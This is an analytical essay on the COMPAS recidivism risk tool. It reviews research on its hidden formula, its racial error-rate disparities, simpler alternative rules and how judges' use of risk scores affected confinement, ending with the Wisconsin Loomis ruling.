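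On the violent scale, each extra year of age lowers the score by 0.205 points until about age 22, but by only 0.026 points after 48. An 18-year-old with no record before the current arrest and no problems at school or work would score −1.88. That is just inside the Medium band under the cut-offs in Northpointe's manual for its composite norm group, and the same person would become a low risk at 19. The age curve is an estimate and Broward may have used another norm group, so this may not have happened to anyone there. If the weights were published, a defence lawyer could quickly check whether it had.

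The effect of criminal history was much harder to recover. After subtracting the age curve, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict what was left of each score from the person's record. Even flexible machine learning methods did badly, and they concluded that both scales seem to depend only weakly on criminal history. The company's explanation was that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. In their 2020 rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with arrests, got a somewhat clearer pattern, and acknowledged that cleaner records might reveal how the general scale uses criminal history. ProPublica's regression also suggests that the record matters, since each prior offence raised the odds of a higher-risk score. The result for age is fairly convincing, but I would not put much weight on the one for criminal history.

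They also suggest that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history. They argue that ProPublica found otherwise because it sorted everyone into three wide age bands. Their evidence is that race hardly helps to predict the part of the score that age doesn't explain. In a linear model of the general scale, adding race reduces the typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562.

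Even this small a gain in accuracy can go with a sizeable gap between groups. The gain removes about 4% of the remaining variance, since 1 − (0.562/0.573)² = 0.038. If half the people are Black, as in Broward, a gap of about 0.2 raw points between Black defendants and others with similar ages and records would produce a gain of that size. That is about a third of the width of the Medium band, which spans 0.6 points. This is a rough calculation, and the missing questions on schooling and work could account for the gap. Still, the reconstruction is consistent with a good part of what ProPublica found.

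COMPAS can be compared with a rule based on age alone without reconstructing its formula. The median age at assessment in Broward was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts an arrest only for people aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was higher for white defendants by about the same amount. These gaps are roughly half the size of those in COMPAS. Anyone who calls COMPAS biased because of its error rates would have to say the same of this rule, which uses only age.

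### Low scores for people with long records

Rudin and colleagues also searched the Broward files for people whose violence scores looked too low. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon and battery on police officers, scored 1, the lowest possible. Another person who scored 1 had nine arrests and a charge of attempted murder, and later faced charges of armed sexual battery and kidnapping. Nothing in the published formula except age can lower a score, and they argue that age makes little further difference among older people. They therefore think such scores should be impossible unless someone entered wrong information or left some out.

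Calling these low scores "impossible" is too strong. The 51-year-old man in Northpointe's manual scored only 3 despite his record of violence. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge in a note in their preprint that some of the listed charges may be the ones that led to the assessment. COMPAS leaves out the current offence by design, which is why a person charged with kidnapping, but with no earlier record, scored 1. A clerk who saw these files would have good reason to check them for mistakes, but an outsider cannot tell which ones are mistakes because the records are incomplete and the weights are secret.

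The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions, so mistakes are likely. If staff got 1% of the entries wrong, and the errors were independent, about 75% of forms would have at least one error and 40% would have two or more. Rudin and colleagues overstate the problem when they suggest that almost every questionnaire could contain several errors at that rate. Most errors wouldn't affect the risk scores, which don't use most of the questions. But the violent recidivism scale uses up to 26 of them, and about 23% of people would have an error in at least one of those.

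### Glenn Rodríguez's parole hearing

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, had an error of this kind on his COMPAS form, which he noticed only after the parole board refused to release him. Citing two 2017 articles by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, Rudin and colleagues write that he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on their article, also discusses his case.

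To prove that a wrong answer changed his risk level, a prisoner would need to know how much it added to his score. Suppose his raw score on the general scale is 0.25, which is 0.05 points above the composite cut-off for High. If the wrong answer added 0.10, correcting it would move him down to Medium. If it added 0.02, or counted only toward a needs scale, he would stay at High. The manual lists the cut-offs, but the company keeps the answer's weight secret.

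Rodríguez could not make the case himself. Publishing the formula would solve this, but an agency that uses COMPAS could also correct the form and run the software again. A right to a new score would have helped him as much as a right to see the weights.

Transparency would not stop people from making errors. Rudin and colleagues mention a California defendant who killed a bystander after officials released him before trial. Someone had entered his criminal history wrongly into the scoring system, which was simple and public. A simple formula makes errors easier to find, but someone still has to check for them.

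### Twenty strangers against COMPAS

These drawbacks might be worth accepting if the secret formula predicted much better than the alternatives. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, computer scientists at Dartmouth College, tested whether it did in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). This was the *Science Advances* article whose figure of 137 inputs the company complained about.

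Dressel and Farid took 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's Broward files and wrote a short description of each, giving sex, age, the current charge and the adult and juvenile record, but not race. They recruited 400 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read 50 descriptions and predicted whether the defendant would be arrested again within two years. After every answer, they were told whether they were right. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority's answer counted as the group's prediction.

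| | Group of 20 laypeople | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 67.0% | 65.2% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 27.2% | 25.4% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 29.2% | 30.9% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 40.3% | 47.9% |

The groups were as accurate as COMPAS. Individual participants did slightly worse, with a median accuracy of 64%. The groups' mistakes also showed the same racial disparity as COMPAS's, although nobody had told them the defendants' race. When Dressel and Farid repeated the test with 400 other people and included race, the results hardly changed. This supports Sandra Mayson's view that the disparity comes from predicting arrests from past records, whoever makes the prediction.

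They then fitted a statistical model that used only two facts, the defendant's age and number of prior convictions. They trained it on 80% of the Broward defendants, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The model was correct about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. Giving it all seven facts in the descriptions did not improve its accuracy.

Accuracy at one cutoff is a poor measure of COMPAS's worth. Dressel and Farid used ProPublica's flawed two-year file. In the corrected file only 36% of people had a new arrest, so predicting that nobody would be arrested again would be right 64% of the time, compared with about 66% for COMPAS. That prediction is useless for deciding whom to supervise, whereas COMPAS ranks people better than chance. The comparison with the two-fact model is more informative, because it and COMPAS both distinguished between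 people, and did so about equally well.

### The company's answer

The company, equivant, replied quickly, and it was right in its first objection, to the figure of 137 inputs. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of the tool in a New Mexico jail, still repeats the mistake, describing COMPAS as combining 137 questions into risk classifications. But the correction does little to justify using COMPAS. If two public facts predict as well as the six inputs the company counts, some of them built from a long and intrusive interview, an agency using COMPAS still has to explain what the other inputs add.

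The second objection was that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested their model on the same data, which can make a model look better than it is. In fact, they tested it on people left out of the training, and a model with two inputs and thousands of cases has very little room to fit the quirks of its data. The objection also doesn't apply to the laypeople, who used no statistical model. A fairer objection is that the two-fact model was trained on Broward defendants and tested on other Broward defendants, while Northpointe had developed COMPAS elsewhere. This gave the two-fact model an advantage, and a county that wanted to adopt it should first test it on its own records.

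equivant's last argument was that the study had really confirmed the quality of COMPAS, since it again reached an AUC of about 0.70, the accepted standard for such tools. It added that combining many people's judgments is a well-known way to make good predictions. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that COMPAS doesn't work. But a standard that a model using age and prior convictions can also meet cannot show that an agency needs to buy COMPAS.

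### When people get no feedback

A later experiment gave more support to defenders of risk scores. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the test under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. They then changed the conditions and added three other datasets, and algorithms beat people on all three. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Algorithms also did better when both sides had more information about each person.

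These conditions are closer to those in a courtroom. Judges get no immediate feedback on whether someone they release will be arrested in the next two years, and they may never find out. They also see long files, and people may be worse than a formula at deciding which details matter. The original experiment gave people short, tidy descriptions and constant feedback, so it probably overstated how well people predict. Both studies tested laypeople, however, so neither measured how well judges predict.

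Lin and colleagues therefore weaken the claim that laypeople recruited online would serve a court as well as COMPAS, but their results don't affect the comparison between COMPAS and the two-fact model, because a formula based on age and convictions is also an algorithm. A court can accept that formulas predict better than people and still require a formula it can inspect.

### A rule short enough to memorise

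Rudin and other researchers have tried to make the formulas simpler still. Their program CORELS looks for the best short list of if-then rules. It builds lists out of simple conditions and drops a whole family of lists as soon as it can prove that none of them will beat the best one found so far. In their 2020 rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues print one of its results, which predicts a new arrest if the person is:

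- a man aged 19 or 20;
- aged 21 or 22, with two or three prior offences; or
- any age, with more than three prior offences.

A simple rule list predicts a new arrest for defendants who meet any of a few conditions and no new arrest for everyone else. Such lists are short enough for a judge to memorize, and they classify about two thirds of Broward defendants correctly, about the same as COMPAS. According to Rudin and colleagues, they also do about as well as far more complicated machine learning models.

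A reader can also see the list's faults at once. It flags a man of 19 with no record, but not a man of 18 or a woman of 19. A 22-year-old with three priors is no longer flagged after turning 23, while a 60-year-old with four old offences will be flagged for life. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using the list, and they present it partly because its oddities are so visible. COMPAS may contain equally strange steps, such as the drop in the violence score between 18 and 19, but outsiders have to infer them from the edge of a scatterplot.

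The list also gives only a yes or a no, so a probation office could not use it to decide which hundred of its thousand clients need the closest supervision. Nor does it solve the problem of racial disparities. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model of age and prior offences has error rates as unequal between racial groups as those of COMPAS. People who object to those error rates can examine and challenge the formula, but they still have to persuade others that it is unfair.

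### The exchange in the Harvard Data Science Review

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza answered for the company in the journal that had published the reconstruction. They accused the critics of confusing several things, including how complicated a method is, how easy a model is to interpret and whether it is secret. They also pointed out that CORELS is itself a complicated algorithm. Rudin and colleagues replied that only the finished rule matters to the person it is applied to, however much computing went into finding it. I think they are right, but the company was also right that simplicity and openness are different things, since a company could publish a complicated formula or keep a two-line rule secret.

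The larger disagreement is about what the secrecy protects. Rudin and colleagues understood the company to say that COMPAS is a logistic regression on a small number of transformed inputs. If so, they asked, why would anyone need a company to build it or lawyers to guard it? As they understood the company's reply, COMPAS is a set of scales for different purposes, each grounded in criminological theory. They answered that the theory has not made the predictions better than those of tools built without it. The theory may also go out of date, because the relation between age and crime has changed considerably in many parts of the United States, and outsiders cannot check whether the formula reflects the change.

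The theory matters more for the other half of COMPAS, its assessment of needs. Greg Ridgeway, a criminologist who commented on the article, thought Rudin and colleagues had overlooked this half. They replied that they doubted whether it requires so much private information, such as whether the person's mother was ever arrested. Accuracy in predicting arrests cannot settle this, because a question about drug use may be worthless for the risk score and still help a probation officer choose a treatment programme. The company would need evidence that the longer interview leads to better treatment, and nobody in the exchange offered any.

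The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS at sentencing on the understanding that scores are only advice, which judges may discount. The law professor Brandon Garrett pointed out that a judge who does not know how much a score already reflects a defendant's age or record cannot sensibly adjust it for something new, such as a place on a drug programme. The judge may count the same fact twice or leave it out, so the choice is between ignoring the score and largely following it. This seems to me a better argument for openness than the reconstruction, because it holds even if every COMPAS score is correct.

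Rudin and colleagues want judges to have some kind of score. They regard a judge's unaided reasoning as another black box, and probably a more biased and less consistent one. This puts them at odds with the civil rights groups that wanted courts to stop using such tools. They also noticed that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, and welcomed this as a big change. A patent would let outsiders read the formula while stopping competitors from selling it, so the company does not strictly need secrecy to protect its commercial interest.

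### When equally good formulas disagree

If many formulas predict about equally well, as the success of simple rules suggests, a prisoner's rating may depend on which one the agency happened to choose. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens in Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. RisCanvi, which is unrelated to COMPAS, uses 43 facts about a prisoner to predict whether they will return to prison on a new sentence within five years of release.

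Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal definition of reoffending into a program, which they applied to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They then searched for simple scoring systems that add whole-number points for each fact and in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. They narrowed the systems with nearly the best accuracy to those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups, which left 78.

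All 78 systems gave the same answer for about 70% of the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two systems picked at random gave the same answer about a given person 91% of the time, even though they often weighted the same facts very differently. Most of the cases where systems differed were close to the cutoff.

Earlier studies had found more disagreement among models on the COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agree more because the models had to meet conditions on fairness and rehabilitation as well as predict well. If that is right, an agency can make its choice of formula less arbitrary by requiring the formula to meet conditions beyond accuracy.

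For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 systems produces, citing the legal principle that courts should resolve doubt in favour of the accused. A prisoner normally cannot find out that an equally good formula would have rated them a lower risk, so the rule gives them the lower score without their having to appeal. The table compares this rule with the alternatives for people released in 2019, using return to prison as the outcome.

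| | Correct | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as now used | 71.5% | 5% | 84% |
| Complex machine learning model | 63.6% | 47% | 12% |
| Single points system, chosen for accuracy | 64.6% | 43% | 17% |
| Lowest score from 78 systems | 71.2% | 28% | 31% |

The second and third rows support Rudin's general claim in another country and on better data, since the points system did about as well as the complex model. The last row is harder to judge. The lowest-score rule wrongly flags far fewer people than a single points system does, but it misses almost twice the share of those who return to prison. It is also much harsher than RisCanvi, the tool now in use. RisCanvi wrongly flagged about 70 of the people who stayed out of prison and missed about 460 who returned, while the lowest-score rule would have wrongly flagged about 370 and missed about 170. The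 rule could therefore leave many more Catalan prisoners with a bad rating, even though it sounds lenient.

Taking the lowest score may also have worked partly because of how the researchers assembled the training data. For releases between 2015 and 2018, they could include people who had already returned to prison but not people who had stayed out, because the five years were not yet over. About 55% of the people in the training data had returned to prison, compared with 29% of those in the test. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score partly corrects for this. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the problem and note that any agency building a tool from recent releases would also face it.

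The rule's results also depend on how many formulas the agency collects. Adding a formula can lower a prisoner's lowest score but never raise it, so an agency with 1,000 formulas would be more lenient than one with 78. The choice of how many to use depends as much on how many missed reoffenders the public will accept as on statistics. If the formulas were public points systems, a prisoner could at least see which one had produced the score and what the others would have given.

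## Whether the scores changed who was confined

Judges decide whom to jail, so the error rates, arrest records and formulas in the dispute cannot show whether anyone went to jail or stayed out because of a score. Defenders say the scores restrain biased judges and reduce incarceration, while the civil rights groups predicted that the scores would deepen racial disparities. To test either claim, researchers need to know what judges did before they had the scores and how they responded to the scores.

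### One tool in two counties

Suppose two counties adopt the same tool. After that, judges in both confine 60% of the defendants it rates High and 20% of those it rates Low, whatever their race. The tool rates 60% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants High, roughly the shares that COMPAS rated higher risk in Broward. Judges therefore confine 44 of every 100 Black defendants (36 rated High and 8 rated Low) and 34 of every 100 white defendants (21 rated High and 13 rated Low).

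| | Black defendants confined, per 100 | White defendants confined, per 100 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First county, before | 50 | 42 | 8 | 1.19 |
| Second county, before | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1.50 |
| Both counties, after | 44 | 34 | 10 | 1.29 |

Confinement falls for both races in both counties. In the first county, the racial gap grows because more white defendants have the low ratings that lead judges to be lenient. In the second, where judges had been much harsher on Black defendants, the same tool halves the gap. The tool's calibration and error rates could be identical in both counties. In a third county, where judges ignored the ratings, the tool would not affect who was confined.

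Massachusetts had a result similar to the first county's, but the cause was a bail reform rather than a risk score. Since 2017, judges in the state have had to consider what a defendant can afford when they set bail. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) cites a Harvard Kennedy School report that the share of white people in pretrial detention fell by 40% and the share of Black people by 3.1%. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate therefore rose by about 60% (0.969 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.6).

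Psychologists call these two problems *test bias* and *disparate impact*. *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) uses the first term for a score that predicts differently for different groups, and the second for a tool that makes legal outcomes more unequal than they were before. Either can occur without the other. The first county's tool has a disparate impact even if its scores are perfectly calibrated. A 2023 study by Lowder and others, which Lawson and colleagues cite, found the reverse with a pretrial tool in several jurisdictions. The tool showed predictive bias, but adopting it did not worsen the racial gap in release, and more defendants of both races got out without having to pay.

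### Broward's sentences before and after COMPAS

In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (2024), Bahl, Topaz and colleagues estimated how COMPAS affected Broward County judges' decisions to include confinement in a sentence. They collected more than ten thousand court records from before and after the county adopted the tool.

Their model is a *directed acyclic graph*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never loop back. To draw one, researchers must state which factors they think influence which others, and therefore which ones they must hold fixed. For example, a serious charge might lead to a longer sentence and also go with a higher score. Researchers who left out the charge would then mistake its effect on the sentence for an effect of the score.

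Bahl and colleagues found that people with low scores were much less likely to be confined than comparable people before COMPAS, and people with high scores much more likely. There were many low scorers, and the net effect was less confinement for both Black and white defendants. But the racial gap in confinement widened, which they attribute to Black defendants' higher scores. If they are right, the defenders' claim about incarceration and the critics' claim about disparity are both true of Broward.

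One reason to be careful with this result is that other things may have changed at the same time. Broward adopted COMPAS partly to avoid needing another jail, and a county under that pressure might have confined fewer people even without the scores. A comparison over time can separate the effect of the scores from the effect of other changes only if the model includes those changes, or if some defendants never received scores and can serve as a comparison group.

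Sentencing judges in Broward County may not have seen the scores. The county used them mainly before trial, and Florida was not among the nine states ProPublica listed where judges received risk assessments at sentencing. This doesn't rule out that some sentencing judges in Broward saw them. The scores could also have affected sentences indirectly, because research on bail has found that detention before trial affects the chance of a conviction. A low score could get someone released, and the release could lead to a lighter sentence from a judge who never saw the score.

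The split between low and high scorers could appear even if the scores had no influence on judges. Suppose half of defendants have steady work, and judges have always jailed 20% of those defendants and 60% of the rest. If court records don't include employment, the old records show only the overall jailing rate of 40%. The COMPAS questionnaire, however, covers work. If everyone with a steady job is scored low and everyone else high, low scorers would appear to be jailed 20 percentage points less often than before and high scorers 20 points more often, although no judge has changed anything. A good statistical model reduces this problem by matching people on the recorded facts, but they may still differ in ways the records don't show.

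This would not explain why confinement fell for both races, since the average in the example stays at 40%. The jail pressure or the scores might explain it. A stronger test would compare Broward defendants just below a COMPAS cutoff with those just above it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the label, so a sudden jump in confinement at the cutoff would be good evidence that the label mattered.

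### Virginia's judges

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined a points-based tool that Virginia introduced for drug, larceny and fraud sentences in July 2002. Legislators wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. If a defendant's score fell below a cutoff, a box on the front of the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

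People who scored just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people who scored just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the recommendation influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people it covered got the alternative.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the net effect by comparing the change among defendants eligible for the tool with the change among ineligible defendants over the same years, which removes any trend that affected both groups equally. They found no net change in incarceration, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the tool less over time.

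Age was part of the reason. The tool gave young defendants high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool arrived, the chance of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. Forecasters would count many of the decisions to depart from the recommendations as errors, but a judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old is not misjudging risk. COMPAS also weighs youth heavily, so the same conflict probably arises wherever judges use it at sentencing.

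Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across the state, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where judges responded most to the low-risk label, both because Black defendants had higher scores there and because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. Correcting the formula could address the difference in scores but not the difference in leniency.

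Stevenson and Doleac (2024) published a revised version in an economics journal and again found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Their simulations suggest that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

A separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for the same kinds of crime also found uneven treatment of low-risk offenders. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges turned down the recommended alternatives to jail more often when the offender was Black. Black offenders were 6% less likely to get probation than otherwise similar offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. This is evidence that judges applied the recommendations unequally, but not that the tool made sentencing more unequal, because the same judges might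 have treated Black offenders even worse without it.

The Tulane researcher, Yi-Jen Ho, also concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommended alternative, compared with almost 26% when the judge chose incarceration instead. But the judges presumably incarcerated people who worried them for reasons the score had missed, so some of that difference would have existed whatever the sentence.

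### Twenty-one studies of other tools

Lawson and colleagues looked for every study from any country, published or not, of how risk tools affected racial disparities in legal decisions. They found 21, all American. Ten reported that a tool neither created nor worsened disparities, eight reported that it reduced them or would have, and three reported that it had a disparate impact. In one of those three, white probationers with low scores got longer sentences than Black probationers with similar scores, so only two studies found harm to Black defendants.

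The reviewers also rated the quality of each study:

| | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disparate impact | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Disparate impact | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The review is strong evidence against the claim that risk scores generally make disparities worse. Its evidence that tools can reduce disparities is weaker. Of the five strong studies in the first row, only two compared decisions before and after a tool was introduced, two looked only at the period afterwards, and one was a simulation. At least two of the eight favourable results come from simulations of what would have happened if officials had followed the scores, and the Virginia evidence suggests they often do not. Three of the 21 studies examined a juvenile detention programme in which the tool was one of several reforms.

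A finding of no change is also a modest success. In seven of the ten studies that reported no change, racial disparities existed and persisted. UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* (2024), a policy brief on the review, advises officials that there is more and stronger evidence for using scores to reduce disparities than against it. That comparison is fair, but the evidence on both sides is not very strong. The MacArthur Foundation funded the review through a grant led by Sarah Desmarais and John Monahan, who have both defended pretrial tools in print.

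The review's count depends partly on how it classified a study of Virginia. The reviewers put Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 paper among the three that found a disparate impact, although it found no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide. They also rated it weak because of unanswered questions about its statistical model. A reader could reasonably move it to the other row, which would leave one weak study showing harm to Black defendants.

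None of the 21 studies tested COMPAS. Sixteen examined decisions made before the case was settled, and most of those involved short checklists such as the Public Safety Assessment. The review therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the findings of Bahl and colleagues, who measured the effect on sentences.

Later work on one of the favourable cases suggests that a benefit may not last. Lawson and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Sloan that found a pretrial tool narrowed racial and ethnic gaps in detention. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) analyses what appears to be the same policy, in a large Texas county that switched to risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5% and release on bonds that required no money rose by 6.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

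Federal figures look better over a longer period. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, published in *Federal Probation*, covers more than 650,000 cases from 2004 to 2024. The racial disparity in recommendations to detain fell by 75%, with a lasting drop after the federal risk tool came into full use in 2011. However, judges decide whether to accept these recommendations.

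### Scores that come with a recommendation

The most direct way to measure a tool's influence is to randomize which cases a judge sees it in. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) did this with the Public Safety Assessment. In its preliminary data, the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences in those decisions, though it seemed to increase an existing difference between men and women. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* describes a similar pattern nationwide. Judges vary widely in how often they follow these tools and frequently ignore them, so adopting one has done little to reduce money bail or detention.

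Kentucky got a much larger response by changing its advice to judges on how to use the score. Its judges already had risk predictions when, in June 2011, a new policy recommended that they set no money bail for people at low or moderate risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separated the effect of this advice from that of the predictions. For cases near the cutoff for the recommendation, the advice alone increased decisions to set no money bail by 30% to 40%.

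Albright's explanation is that when a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a crime, part of the blame falls on whoever wrote the policy. Stevenson and Doleac suspected the same thing in Virginia, where a second tool, for sex offenders, could only authorise longer sentences. But sentences for rape fell after the state introduced it, perhaps because a low score protected lenient judges from blame.

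For COMPAS, this means that the instructions each agency attaches to a decile may matter as much as the formula.

Judges do not always follow clear advice to release people. New York City's pretrial assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Judges followed that advice about half the time in nonviolent felony cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), reporting on John Jay College research. The researchers found that the overrides led to unnecessary jailing and widened racial disparities in bail.

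*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) examined bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, although judges might have good reasons to do so, since they can learn things about a defendant that a checklist leaves out. Bail suits an algorithm because the judge's legal task is mostly to predict whether someone will return to court and stay out of trouble. At sentencing, blame and youth also count, so a judge can properly depart from an accurate score.

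## What changed in COMPAS and in its use

Seven weeks after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that judges could consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the scores came with written warnings. Of the changes in how courts use COMPAS, this one has the clearest link to ProPublica's findings. COMPAS's maker, equivant, has since explained more about some of its formulas and built simpler tools, and some places use other products. Equivant's public documents record no change made to even out COMPAS's error rates between Black and white defendants, though people often describe the tool as having been revised under pressure.

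### How Eric Loomis was sentenced

Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Eric Loomis with five offences after a drive-by shooting. They said he had driven the car during the shooting, but he said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement the other three were "read in", which in Wisconsin means the prosecution drops them but the judge may still take them into account.

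The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment with high scores for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. It also included a warning from the state's corrections department that risk scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the high scores were factors in choosing the sentence.

Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years of confinement followed by five years of supervision. The maximum for the two charges was seventeen and a half years.

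Loomis asked to be sentenced again without the score. An expert witness for the defence, David Thompson, testified that judges knew too little about COMPAS to use it for decisions about prison. He said they did not even know whether it compared a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused the request and said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

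### The three due-process arguments

Loomis argued on three grounds, none of them about race, that using the score had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

Loomis first argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check a score whose formula was a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices thought the comparison imperfect, because Loomis and the judge had seen the same COMPAS report. It listed 21 questions with his answers, which showed 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts made the scores unreliable.

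That reply covers mistakes in the answers but not in the formula. Loomis could have shown that he had 11 arrests instead of 12, but he could not have shown that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight.

Loomis's second argument was that he had a right to an individual sentence, while COMPAS predicts how groups behave. The justices agreed that letting the score decide the sentence could raise a due process problem. But they thought that using it as one factor among several gave the judge more information about the individual. They expected judges to set aside scores that did not fit the person, as corrections staff are supposed to do in about one case in ten.

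The third argument concerned COMPAS's use of sex. Loomis said the software treated being male as a cause of crime, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The justices decided that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on this factor. They did not decide whether using it violated the separate guarantee of equal protection, because Loomis had not raised that claim.

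All the justices agreed to uphold the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

### What Wisconsin judges may do with a score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. Judges may use it to find low-risk people they could keep out of prison, to help assess whether supervision would be safe, and to set its conditions, such as drug tests. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

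These rules are hard to reconcile because a judge who decides that a defendant cannot be supervised safely in the community has usually decided to lock that person up. Horne had cited the scores for this purpose. The justices accepted it because Horne had given other reasons and said that the scores made no difference.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, where she wrote that judges may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it. An appeals court would struggle to enforce that distinction, because a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, and usually the only evidence is what the judge said. A sentence would probably survive an appeal if the judge gave other good reasons for it and said the score confirmed them.

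Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now list the limits on its use and give five warnings:

- The company has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores rate a disproportionate share of minority offenders as higher risk.
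- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Agencies must keep checking and updating such tools as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments to use in treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The fourth warning was already partly out of date. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a staff memo, announced that from 25 January 2016 the software would compare people with others assessed in Wisconsin. The main new norm group consisted of 76,776 assessments. The warning's reference to a "national sample" was therefore wrong for anyone assessed after that date, though it did apply to Loomis, who was assessed earlier. The part about validation was still correct, because changing the norm group does not test whether people with high scores in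 Wisconsin are arrested more often.

The justices had expected the warnings to need changes and asked for regular updates.

### What the court took from ProPublica

ProPublica published its findings on 23 May 2016, after the justices had heard arguments on 5 April but before they ruled on 13 July. The opinion cites both ProPublica's main article and its article on methods. It quotes the finding that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly judged higher risk, and notes that Northpointe disputed it.

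This is good evidence that ProPublica's article influenced the warning about minority offenders. The justices also had other grounds for it, including a 2015 law review article by Cecelia Klingele on the limits of such tools. The other four warnings concern secrecy, group data, local testing and the tool's purpose. They would have made sense without ProPublica's article, because Loomis's side had already raised these issues or they followed from Northpointe's own manual. The ban on using scores to set the length of a sentence came from the corrections department's existing instructions.

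The opinion is less reliable on what ProPublica found. It cites *Machine Bias*, together with a 2008 study, for the claim that COMPAS predicts recidivism better among white offenders than Black ones, but ProPublica's analysis had found that the scores ranked people about equally well within each race. The warning is also vaguer than the article. It covers only the share of minority offenders rated higher risk, which Northpointe never denied, and omits ProPublica's complaint, which was about people who got that rating and were not arrested again.

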